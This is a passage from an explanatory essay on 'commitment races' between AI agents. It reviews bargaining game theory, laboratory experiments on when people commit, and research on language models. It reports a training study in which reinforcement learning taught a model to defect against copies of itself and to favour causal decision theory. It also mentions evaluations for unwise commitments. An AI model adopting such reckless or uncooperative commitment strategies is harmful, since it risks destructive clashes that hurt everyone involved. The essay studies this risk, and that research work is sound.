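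| 1 day | 7% |
| 3 days | 19% |
| 10 days | 56% |
| 30 days | 100% |

These AIs ignore the danger when they decide whether to lock in a demand. Suppose they split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand, and both get nothing if they clash. Let *v* be the probability that the other AI locks in its demand before it can see this one's. Locking in a demand for 60 per cent is then worth 60(1 − *v*). Waiting is worth 50(1 − *v*) + 40*v* = 50 − 10*v*, because an AI that has waited can accept the remaining 40 per cent. Locking in is better only if *v* is below 1/5. A long delay therefore makes a clash more likely between AIs that race, but it also gives a cautious AI a reason to wait.

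If verification were instantaneous, the AIs could never clash by accident, but both would hurry to commit because the first to do so would get 60 per cent. If verification were impossible, an early demand couldn't influence the other AI, so neither would hurry. The worst case is in between, when an AI expects the other to read its commitment in time but must act before it can read the other's.

The Center warns that others could exploit a clause that withdraws the demand in a clash. For example, suppose two AIs with the clause would both withdraw and share equally, while an AI with the clause would accept 40 per cent from an AI without it.

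| | Other has the clause | Other has no clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Clause** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **No clause** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same as before, with "no clause" in place of locking in and "clause" in place of waiting. An AI that thinks the other is more than four-fifths likely to include the clause does better by leaving it out. If both AIs think this, both leave it out and they clash.

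A narrower clause would withdraw the demand only if the other AI's commitment contained the same clause. An AI that left the clause out would then get 0 instead of 60, so it would have a good reason to include it if it could read the other's clause in time. The renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe make a similar check. But an AI that has already locked in an unconditional demand, because it couldn't yet verify the other's clause, will still clash with the other AI, so the narrower clause works best when verification is fast.

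### Whether long thought makes an agent unreadable

In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, Lee's second deadline is the point at which an agent's reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. This deadline matters less if others can check the agent in some other way. Suppose an AI thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years and decides to refuse any demand above 50 per cent. It can put a short program in charge of the negotiation and supply a proof that the program will refuse such demands. Its rivals then only have to check the program and make sure that the AI can't replace it, rather than follow the thousand years of thought.

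This works for AIs that can inspect each other's hardware or share an institution they trust. An ASI on the far side of the universe can't hand over a program or show a lock. Others can know it only by predicting what it would do, so the deadline is most likely to matter in the acausal trades Lee has in mind.

A puzzle called "agent simulates predictor" shows how thinking too much can hurt an agent. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it concludes that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. An open box contains $1,000, and the agent can take either the closed box or both. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it simulates the predictor and learns what is in the closed box. It then takes both boxes, since this gets it an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. If the predictor foresees this, or can't tell what the agent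 will do and so leaves the closed box empty, the agent gets only $1,000. A simpler agent that quickly and visibly settled on taking only the closed box would have got $1 million.

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime participant in these discussions, suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its resources and without simulating the predictor, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. This supports Lee's claim that an agent can think for too long. But the agent needs to be quick only about the decision the predictor has to foresee. In a discussion of Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), a commenter pointed out that deliberation takes time, so an agent could commit early and keep refining its beliefs.

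The discussion also included an argument that the deadline may be later than it looks, because a predictor that can learn from closely similar cases doesn't have to run all of the agent's reasoning. If it has worked out what a thousand similar agents would do, it may predict the next one well, however long that agent thinks. But the prediction is only probable, and a rival deciding whether to surrender may want more certainty.

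Another participant doubted that the puzzle was a fair test of an agent. In the extreme case, a weak predictor could be a single line of code that always defects, labelled as having foreseen the agent's defection. An agent loses nothing by thinking for a long time against such a predictor, because no decision would have changed the prediction. Long thought hurts the agent only when the predictor can respond to a short, clear decision but can't follow a long argument.

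It also matters what an agent does when it can't read its opponent's commitment. A predictor that leaves the box empty whenever it is unsure has in effect committed itself against everyone it can't read. In Chicken, a driver who can't read his opponent has to rely on what he believes about unreadable drivers in general. If he thinks most of them Swerve, he will Dare, and an opponent who has secretly committed to Dare will crash into him.

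The commenter who imagined a trading partner running a simulation for only 100 steps didn't explain why it would stop there, but it might stop because running more steps would lower its payoff by more than the information is worth. Suppose a driver in Chicken thinks his opponent is equally likely to Swerve or Dare. Without simulating her, he gets 2 on average. If he knew what she would do, he would get 4 when she Swerves and 1 when she Dares, or 2.5 on average. The information is worth 0.5 to him, so if each step of simulation lowers his payoff by 0.005, he should never run more than 100 steps.

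If he is already 90 per cent sure that she will Swerve, he expects 3.6 without reading and 3.7 with it. The information is worth only 0.1, so he should stop after 20 steps at most. A driver this confident is therefore among the least willing to look for a commitment to Dare, even though he most needs to learn of it if she has made one.

A reader who stops at step 100 will be influenced by a decision he finds at step 50 only if he can see that the agent won't reverse it later, even after step 100. The agent can reassure him by making the decision irrevocable at step 50, but Kokotajlo worries about this sort of haste. It would be safer for the agent to use those early steps to adopt a rule that leaves room for later thought, provided the reader can understand the rule in the steps he has left.

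### Commitments that others may misread

Fast verification can still occasionally go wrong. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) argued that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of moving first. In his example, a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader's moves are called Press and Relax here, and the follower's are called Yield and Resist. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

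| | Follower Yields | Follower Resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader Presses** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader Relaxes** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose simultaneously, then whatever the follower does, the leader does better by Relaxing, so the follower Resists and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader can Press, the follower's best response is to Yield, and the leader gets 5.

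Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If he is certain the leader will Press, he will treat any signal that she has Relaxed as an error and Yield anyway. But then she can Relax and get 6, so he can't be certain she will Press. In the only equilibrium without randomness, he ignores the signal and they get 4 each, as if they had moved simultaneously.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring strategies that involve chance. If the leader Presses 99 per cent of the time, a signal that she has Relaxed is equally likely to be true or false. The follower is then willing to randomise, and if he Yields about 49 per cent of the time when he sees that signal, she gains nothing by Relaxing more often. Her average payoff is almost 4.99, so the noise barely reduces it.

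More generally, if the signal is wrong with probability *ε*, the leader's payoff in this equilibrium is 5 − *ε*/(1 − 2*ε*). It is about 4.88 when the signal is 90 per cent accurate and 4.5 when it is 75 per cent accurate. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that the equilibrium exists only when the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate. In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely Presses and gets only slightly more than 4.

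In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to more players. They found that, except in games with special coincidences in their payoffs, at least one of the reasonable outcomes under perfect observation has a close counterpart when observation is slightly noisy. An agent can therefore gain from committing first even if others can't verify the commitment perfectly, although theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

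Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this at Humboldt University in Berlin with payoffs of the same kind. Leaders wrote their moves on stickers inside envelopes, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside would be correct. Everyone had a new partner each round. The main sessions each had 20 leaders and five rounds, and an extra session had 11 leaders and ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders Pressed.

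| Round | Perfect signal | 99% accurate | 90% accurate | 90% accurate, extra session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 9 |

With a noisy signal, most leaders eventually Pressed. Followers generally believed the signal, and when it showed that the leader had Pressed, they Resisted in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to rely on this. The decline after the third round with a perfect signal doesn't fit the theory, and Huck and Müller suspected that those players were bored. The version published in 2000 covered four variants of the game and also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

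The first round may be a better guide to a single encounter between powerful AIs. In that round, leaders had not yet seen how followers would react, and only about a third of them Pressed when one signal in ten was wrong. AIs might get that experience from simulations or smaller negotiations, but until they do, imperfect verification could make them less eager to commit. The experiment also assigned one player to lead, whereas in a commitment race both players can try to lead.

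In Chicken, noise creates a different danger. With a small chance of error, there is still an equilibrium in which the leader Dares and the follower Swerves. But there is also one in which the follower is so sure the leader will Swerve that he dismisses any sign that she will Dare. By Bayes' rule, if a signal is wrong with probability *ε*, he should believe a signal that she has committed to Dare only if he already thought this was more than *ε* likely. Suppose the signal is 99 per cent accurate and he thought there was a 0.5 per cent chance that she would Dare. The signal raises his estimate to only 33 per cent. He Dares, and they crash if the signal was right. An agent whose commitment is unexpected therefore needs unusually reliable verification.

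Slightly reducing the follower's payoff when he checks the leader's move can be even more damaging to commitment than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, even a small reduction leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't see the move at all. A follower who is certain what the leader has done learns nothing by checking, so he won't accept a lower payoff to do so. The leader then has no reason to make a commitment that would be worthwhile only if the follower checked.

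Morgan and Vardy found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, which may describe early AI systems better. The result also depends on what the follower can see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares a follower who can pay to see how much effort the leader has made with one who can pay to see how effective that effort was. Commitment loses all its value in the first case, however low the cost, but keeps its full value in the second if the cost is low enough. This is probably because effectiveness depends partly on luck, so a follower who has correctly guessed the leader's effort can still learn something by looking. Similarly, a rival that thinks it already knows what an AI has committed to might still inspect the AI to learn something else, such as its strength, and discover the commitment while doing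 so.

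## Whether agents that could wait commit early all the same

If Kokotajlo's argument is right, agents who can choose when to commit will do so sooner than is good for them. Economists have modeled this choice and paid people to make it in laboratory experiments. In the models, whether bargainers rush to commit depends heavily on what they still get after giving way.

### When both sides try to commit

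Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published the bleakest of these models in 2008. Before two parties bargain over a sum, each can either try to commit to a demand or wait, and attempts to commit sometimes fail. In the only equilibrium, both try to commit to demanding the entire sum, as Chlaß and Miettinen note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025).

A simplified version shows why. Suppose two uncommitted bargainers split $10 equally, a committed one takes all of it from an uncommitted one, and two committed ones get nothing. If each attempt to commit works 80 per cent of the time, a bargainer's average payoffs are as follows.

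| | Other waits | Other tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| **Try to commit** | $9.00 | $1.80 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. They clash 64 per cent of the time, and each averages $1.80 instead of the $5 they would get if both waited. This rush to commit is stronger than the one Kokotajlo's premises imply, because it doesn't depend on what either side believes about the other.

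This depends on the loser getting nothing, so that giving way is as bad as a clash. In Chicken, a driver who Swerves still gets 1. Let *q* be the probability that an attempt to commit works, and suppose uncommitted drivers both Swerve. Against an opponent who is also trying to commit, waiting is worth 3 − 2*q* and trying is worth *q*(1 − 2*q*) more, so trying is better only if *q* is below 1/2. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to commit more reliably than people do. In Chicken, that reliability gives an AI good reason to hold back if it expects its rival to try to commit, but it also makes committing more tempting if the rival will probably wait.

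The 2008 result also depends on commitments lasting. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides commit before every round of offers, but the commitments lapse if the round ends without a deal. Committing has a small cost, which rises with the share demanded. The bargainer about to make an offer has no reason to commit, because she will see the other's commitment first and can make an offer that meets it. The other bargainer commits to the largest share that she would rather concede than wait for the next round, and they agree immediately.

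The bargainer who stays flexible gets about 47 per cent of the sum, and the other gets 53, if the sum loses a tenth of its value each round, the talks can go on for many rounds, and committing costs almost nothing. Without commitments, she would get about 53 per cent and the other 47. She loses something by staying flexible, but far less than she would in an ultimatum game.

In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen study commitments that decay at random times. Both sides begin with incompatible offers and reach agreement once one side's commitment decays. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. In this model, a rush to commit causes delay rather than a permanent breakdown, and delay is a much smaller loss unless the two sides are fighting in the meantime.

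When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether commitments lead to waste. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare in each round that they will reject anything below a chosen share. If every member must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium. There are efficient equilibria too, but only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave a stubborn member out of the deal. A commitment race would therefore be less dangerous for AI systems that could go ahead without a holdout than for systems that needed everyone's consent.

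### When backing out becomes more expensive

In these models a commitment either binds or doesn't, but in Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* it becomes binding gradually. Two players announce what they intend to do on a fixed date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the penalty for each change grows as the date approaches, and just before the deadline it exceeds anything a player could gain by changing.

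Their example is a company that wants to keep a rival out of its market. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Company fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Company doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each side could choose only once, moving first would be valuable. If the company moved first, it would commit to fighting and get 10. If the rival moved first, it would commit to entering and get 3. Now suppose changing plans at time *t* costs *t*, and the deadline is at time 20. A rival that has entered and faces a fight saves 10 by leaving, so it will leave at any time before 10. The company can therefore drive it out by starting to fight. This raises the company's payoff from 5 to 10, so it is worth the cost until time 5. After time 3, entering would cost the rival more than it could earn. The rival foresees this and stays out from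 the beginning, and the company gets 12 without fighting.

Caruana and Einav prove that in almost all two-player games, the order and exact timing of moves don't affect the result, provided both players can revise their plans often enough. Neither player gains by announcing first, because an early announcement is easy to reverse.

The advantage goes instead to whoever becomes immovable first. In Chicken, a driver heading for a crash gains 1 by swerving, so he remains willing to swerve until the penalty for changing plans reaches 1. Suppose a crash gives one driver 0.2 rather than 0. He gains only 0.8 by swerving, so he becomes immovable a little earlier. The other driver can foresee this and swerves from the start. If the drivers are alike, the result depends on who has the last useful chance to move. With three or more players, the order of moves can matter even when the players differ.

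A player may even start with an action she intends to abandon. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, a player who sticks to her best action throughout gets 1, because the other player exploits it. So she begins with a worse action, which leads him to choose the action she wants. Once it would cost him more than 7 to switch, she pays 7 to switch to her best action and gets 13 − 7 = 6.

Under the theory, agents can think for as long as they like before their positions become fixed. But the theory assumes that they can change their minds without penalty at the start. An AI that could permanently alter its own code on the first day would violate that assumption, and the advantage of moving first would return.

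### Waiting to find out who will give way

An agent may also wait because it can learn from the other side's inaction. *Brook no compromise* (Yao 2024) models two groups that must agree on one of two reforms, with each preferring a different one. A "hard" group would rather have no reform than accept the other's, while a "soft" group would accept it if it had to. Neither group knows whether the other is hard or soft. Chances to commit arrive at random, and when one group commits to its own reform, the other must immediately accept it or leave both with no reform.

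Hard groups commit at the first chance. Soft groups wait, because committing against a hard opponent would destroy a deal they could have accepted. The longer neither side commits, the more likely it is that the opponent is soft, since a hard one would probably have committed by now. Eventually a soft group becomes confident enough to try to commit before a soft opponent does.

How long a soft group waits depends on the stakes. Suppose every group gets about one chance a month to commit and can learn about the other only from its inaction. A soft group that values its own reform at *a*, the other's at *b* and failure at *f* should wait until the odds that its opponent is hard have fallen to (*a* − *b*)/(*b* − *f*). With the payoffs of Chicken, this is (4 − 1)/(1 − 0), or three to one. If its own reform is worth 3, the other's 2 and failure 0, it should wait until the odds are one to two.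 The table applies Yao's formulas to both cases. An avoidable failure happens when a soft group commits before a hard opponent has had its chance to commit.

| Initial chance that the opponent is hard | Wait with payoffs 4, 1, 0 | Avoidable failure against a hard opponent | Wait with payoffs 3, 2, 0 | Avoidable failure against a hard opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 50% | 0.7 months | 25% |
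| 75% | None | 50% | 1.8 months | 8% |
| 90% | 1.1 months | 17% | 2.9 months | 3% |

With the payoffs of Chicken, soft groups rush unless they think their opponent is more than 75% likely to be hard. When giving way is nearly as good as winning, they wait even if a hard opponent is no more likely than a soft one. Yao gives an example from 2017, when Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives brought a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act to the floor. They expected the party's most conservative faction to accept it, but the faction refused, and the law both sides disliked stayed in place.

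Soto worries that being readable puts pressure on an agent to commit early, but Yao finds that leaks make soft groups more patient. Once a group's softness becomes known, even a soft opponent will try to commit against it. The exposed group therefore learns less from the opponent's inaction about whether the opponent is soft, and needs longer to become confident. Even the possibility of leaks lengthens the wait. In one of Yao's numerical cases, a soft group waits 2.5 units of time if softness never leaks and 3.7 if it leaks at a moderate rate. Exposed groups get their way less often, but soft groups are better off on average because they wreck fewer deals.

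If one soft group has stronger reasons to commit quickly, its soft opponent waits longer, so the risk of avoidable failure is greatest when the two are exactly alike. In a commitment race, by contrast, each side's haste is supposed to make the other hurry too.

In Yao's model, groups see every commitment as soon as it happens, so two soft groups never crash. The model therefore omits the danger that both will commit before either can verify what the other has done. It supports Kokotajlo on another point, since soft groups sometimes knowingly commit before they have learned enough.

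### Experiments in which people chose when to commit

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) tested the choice of timing directly with 70 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Two firms supplied the same market, and each could choose its output in period 1, without knowing the other's choice, or wait until period 2 and see whether the other had already committed. In the simpler version, the firms could produce 6, 8 or 12 units.

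| | Other makes 6 | Other makes 8 | Other makes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Make 6** | 72, 72 | 60, 80 | 36, 72 |
| **Make 8** | 80, 60 | 64, 64 | 32, 48 |
| **Make 12** | 72, 36 | 48, 32 | 0, 0 |

Producing 12 is like Daring. If one firm commits to 12, the other does best to produce 6, and they earn 72 and 36 respectively. If both produce 12, they earn nothing. Theorists had predicted that one firm would commit to 12 and the other would wait and give way. In another version, firms could choose any whole number from 3 to 15. All participants played with randomly chosen partners from round to round.

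| | 13 possible outputs | 3 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **People and rounds** | 30 people, 30 rounds | 40 people, 10 rounds |
| **Choices made in period 1** | 543 of 890 (61%) | 136 of 400 (34%) |
| **Markets with the predicted leader and follower** | 24 of 445 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| **Average earnings from committing to 12** | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| **Average earnings from committing to 8** | 59.4 | 61.3 |
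| **Average earnings from waiting** | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Many people committed early, but mostly to moderate amounts. In the simpler version, they committed to 12 in only 38 of 400 choices, and none of the 200 markets had both firms commit to 12.

Aggressive commitments were rare partly because they didn't pay. In 27 markets of the simpler version, one firm committed to making 12 while the other waited. The firm that waited gave way by making 6 in only ten of these markets. In the other 17 it made more, which punished the leader at a cost to itself. People became less willing to give way with experience, punishing 6 of 12 such leaders in the first five rounds and 11 of 15 in the last five. Those who waited behaved more like Yudkowsky's refusers than like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, and leaders who expected them to act like consequentialists lost money.

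Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer a different explanation, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. With realistic amounts of foresight, their model rules out the predicted split into leader and follower. It produces equal outputs, sometimes after a delay, and early commitments to outputs between the equal level and a full leader's. If they are right, shallow thinking can lead to caution, whereas Kokotajlo fears it will lead to ruinous commitments. But people thinking a few steps ahead about a payoff table and a known pool of partners may be a poor guide to an AI that thinks briefly about rivals it has never met.

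In a related experiment, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006, *Endogenous timing in duopoly*) had firms announce when they would produce before choosing how much. Theory predicted that both would choose the early period. But given how people behaved after the announcements, the timing choice was more like a coordination game with two symmetric equilibria, which suggests that a firm's best timing depended on what the other firm chose.

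People may also commit when they have nothing to gain from it. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 people in Jena, Germany, divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves to a minimum share, and each saw the other's commitment before the proposer made an offer. The proposer had good reason to stay uncommitted, since she could wait for the responder's commitment and match it in her offer. Nearly all proposers committed anyway, and so did responders.

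This was the sort of rush Kokotajlo describes, but it did almost no damage, because both sides asked for about half. By the last rounds, almost every commitment was for €5 or €6, and incompatible commitments had nearly disappeared. Agreement was then about 26 percentage points more likely than in an ordinary ultimatum game without commitments. When only the responder could commit, theory predicted that responders would demand €10, but none did.

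The experiment fixed the moment for committing, so it measured whether people committed and how much they demanded, but not how soon they acted. The even split also gave them an obvious agreement to settle on. Kokotajlo's two AIs have no such option, and they would have no practice rounds in which to find one. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a less reassuring 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose how firmly to commit. Learning about the proposer's commitment didn't change what they did, and the risk of deadlock didn't restrain them.

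### Evidence from AI models

Research on AI models in 2025 and 2026 has produced more evidence about their attitudes to bargaining than about when they would commit. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a language model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played against copies of itself. Each copy chose to cooperate or defect. Both got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

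The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. They sampled 16 answers at a time and scored each by how well it would do on average against the others. If a fraction *x* of the others cooperate, cooperating earns 2*x* − 1 and defecting earns 2*x*. A defector always scores one point more, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. After 70 training steps, the model had learned to defect.

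The model's stated views also changed after training. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, it switched from the rival evidential theory to the causal one on 24 of them and the other way on only 2. In 18 of 20 samples, it answered that cooperating with a twin in this game is irrational, compared with none before training.

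This matters for commitment races because near-copies have a reason to hold back that an agent following causal decision theory ignores. Training that spreads the theory would remove this restraint among near-copies, where it works best. The same scoring could also teach recklessness directly. In Chicken, Daring scores higher whenever more than half of the other sampled answers Swerve, so a model that usually Swerved would learn to Dare more until it reached the mixed equilibrium. Its average payoff against its copies would then have fallen from nearly 3 to 2.

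The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models directly on such games. They don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, or how easily other training could reverse it. Leading models currently lean the other way, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each choosing functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, in 100 of 100 samples. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Kokotajlo's worry that AI systems will learn causal decision theory from the experts, but a model that endorses a theory in conversation may not follow it in a negotiation.

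One of the published transcripts shows how committing early can lead to a worse outcome. Before training, Kimi considered whether to hold or slash its prices at a fair where the only other seller was a copy of itself. It first concluded that slashing was better whatever the other seller did. It then noticed that the copy would reason identically, went back and forth several times, and decided to hold. If both copies had bound themselves to the first conclusion, each would have got 0 instead of 1. Further thought clearly helped here, but one transcript isn't enough to tell how often it does.

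An agent needs more than a willingness to cooperate with copies of itself when it faces a different agent. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied how well models predict one another when they can't communicate and their interests partly conflict. In a comment on other researchers' work, Chan argued that acausal cooperation between different models may require quite advanced abilities. A model that assumes others reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. Such a model might put off committing because it assumes its rival is also waiting, when the rival has already committed.

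The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and has posted a brief report on the question (CLR, *Summer Update 2026*, 2026). DiGiovanni's guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous mistake. Such tests can show whether a model would accept a bad commitment when someone offers it one, but not whether it would hurry to make one for fear of being second.

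To measure whether models commit early when they could wait, researchers would have to let a model choose between committing now and thinking further, and vary what it believes about its rival. They could use Huck and colleagues' market game with little change, since it needs only a payoff table and two periods. If models committed to 12 in period 1 more often when they expected the other firm to wait and give way, they would be responding to the incentive Kokotajlo describes. If they did so even when they expected the other firm to commit to 12 as well, they would be racing without a good reason.
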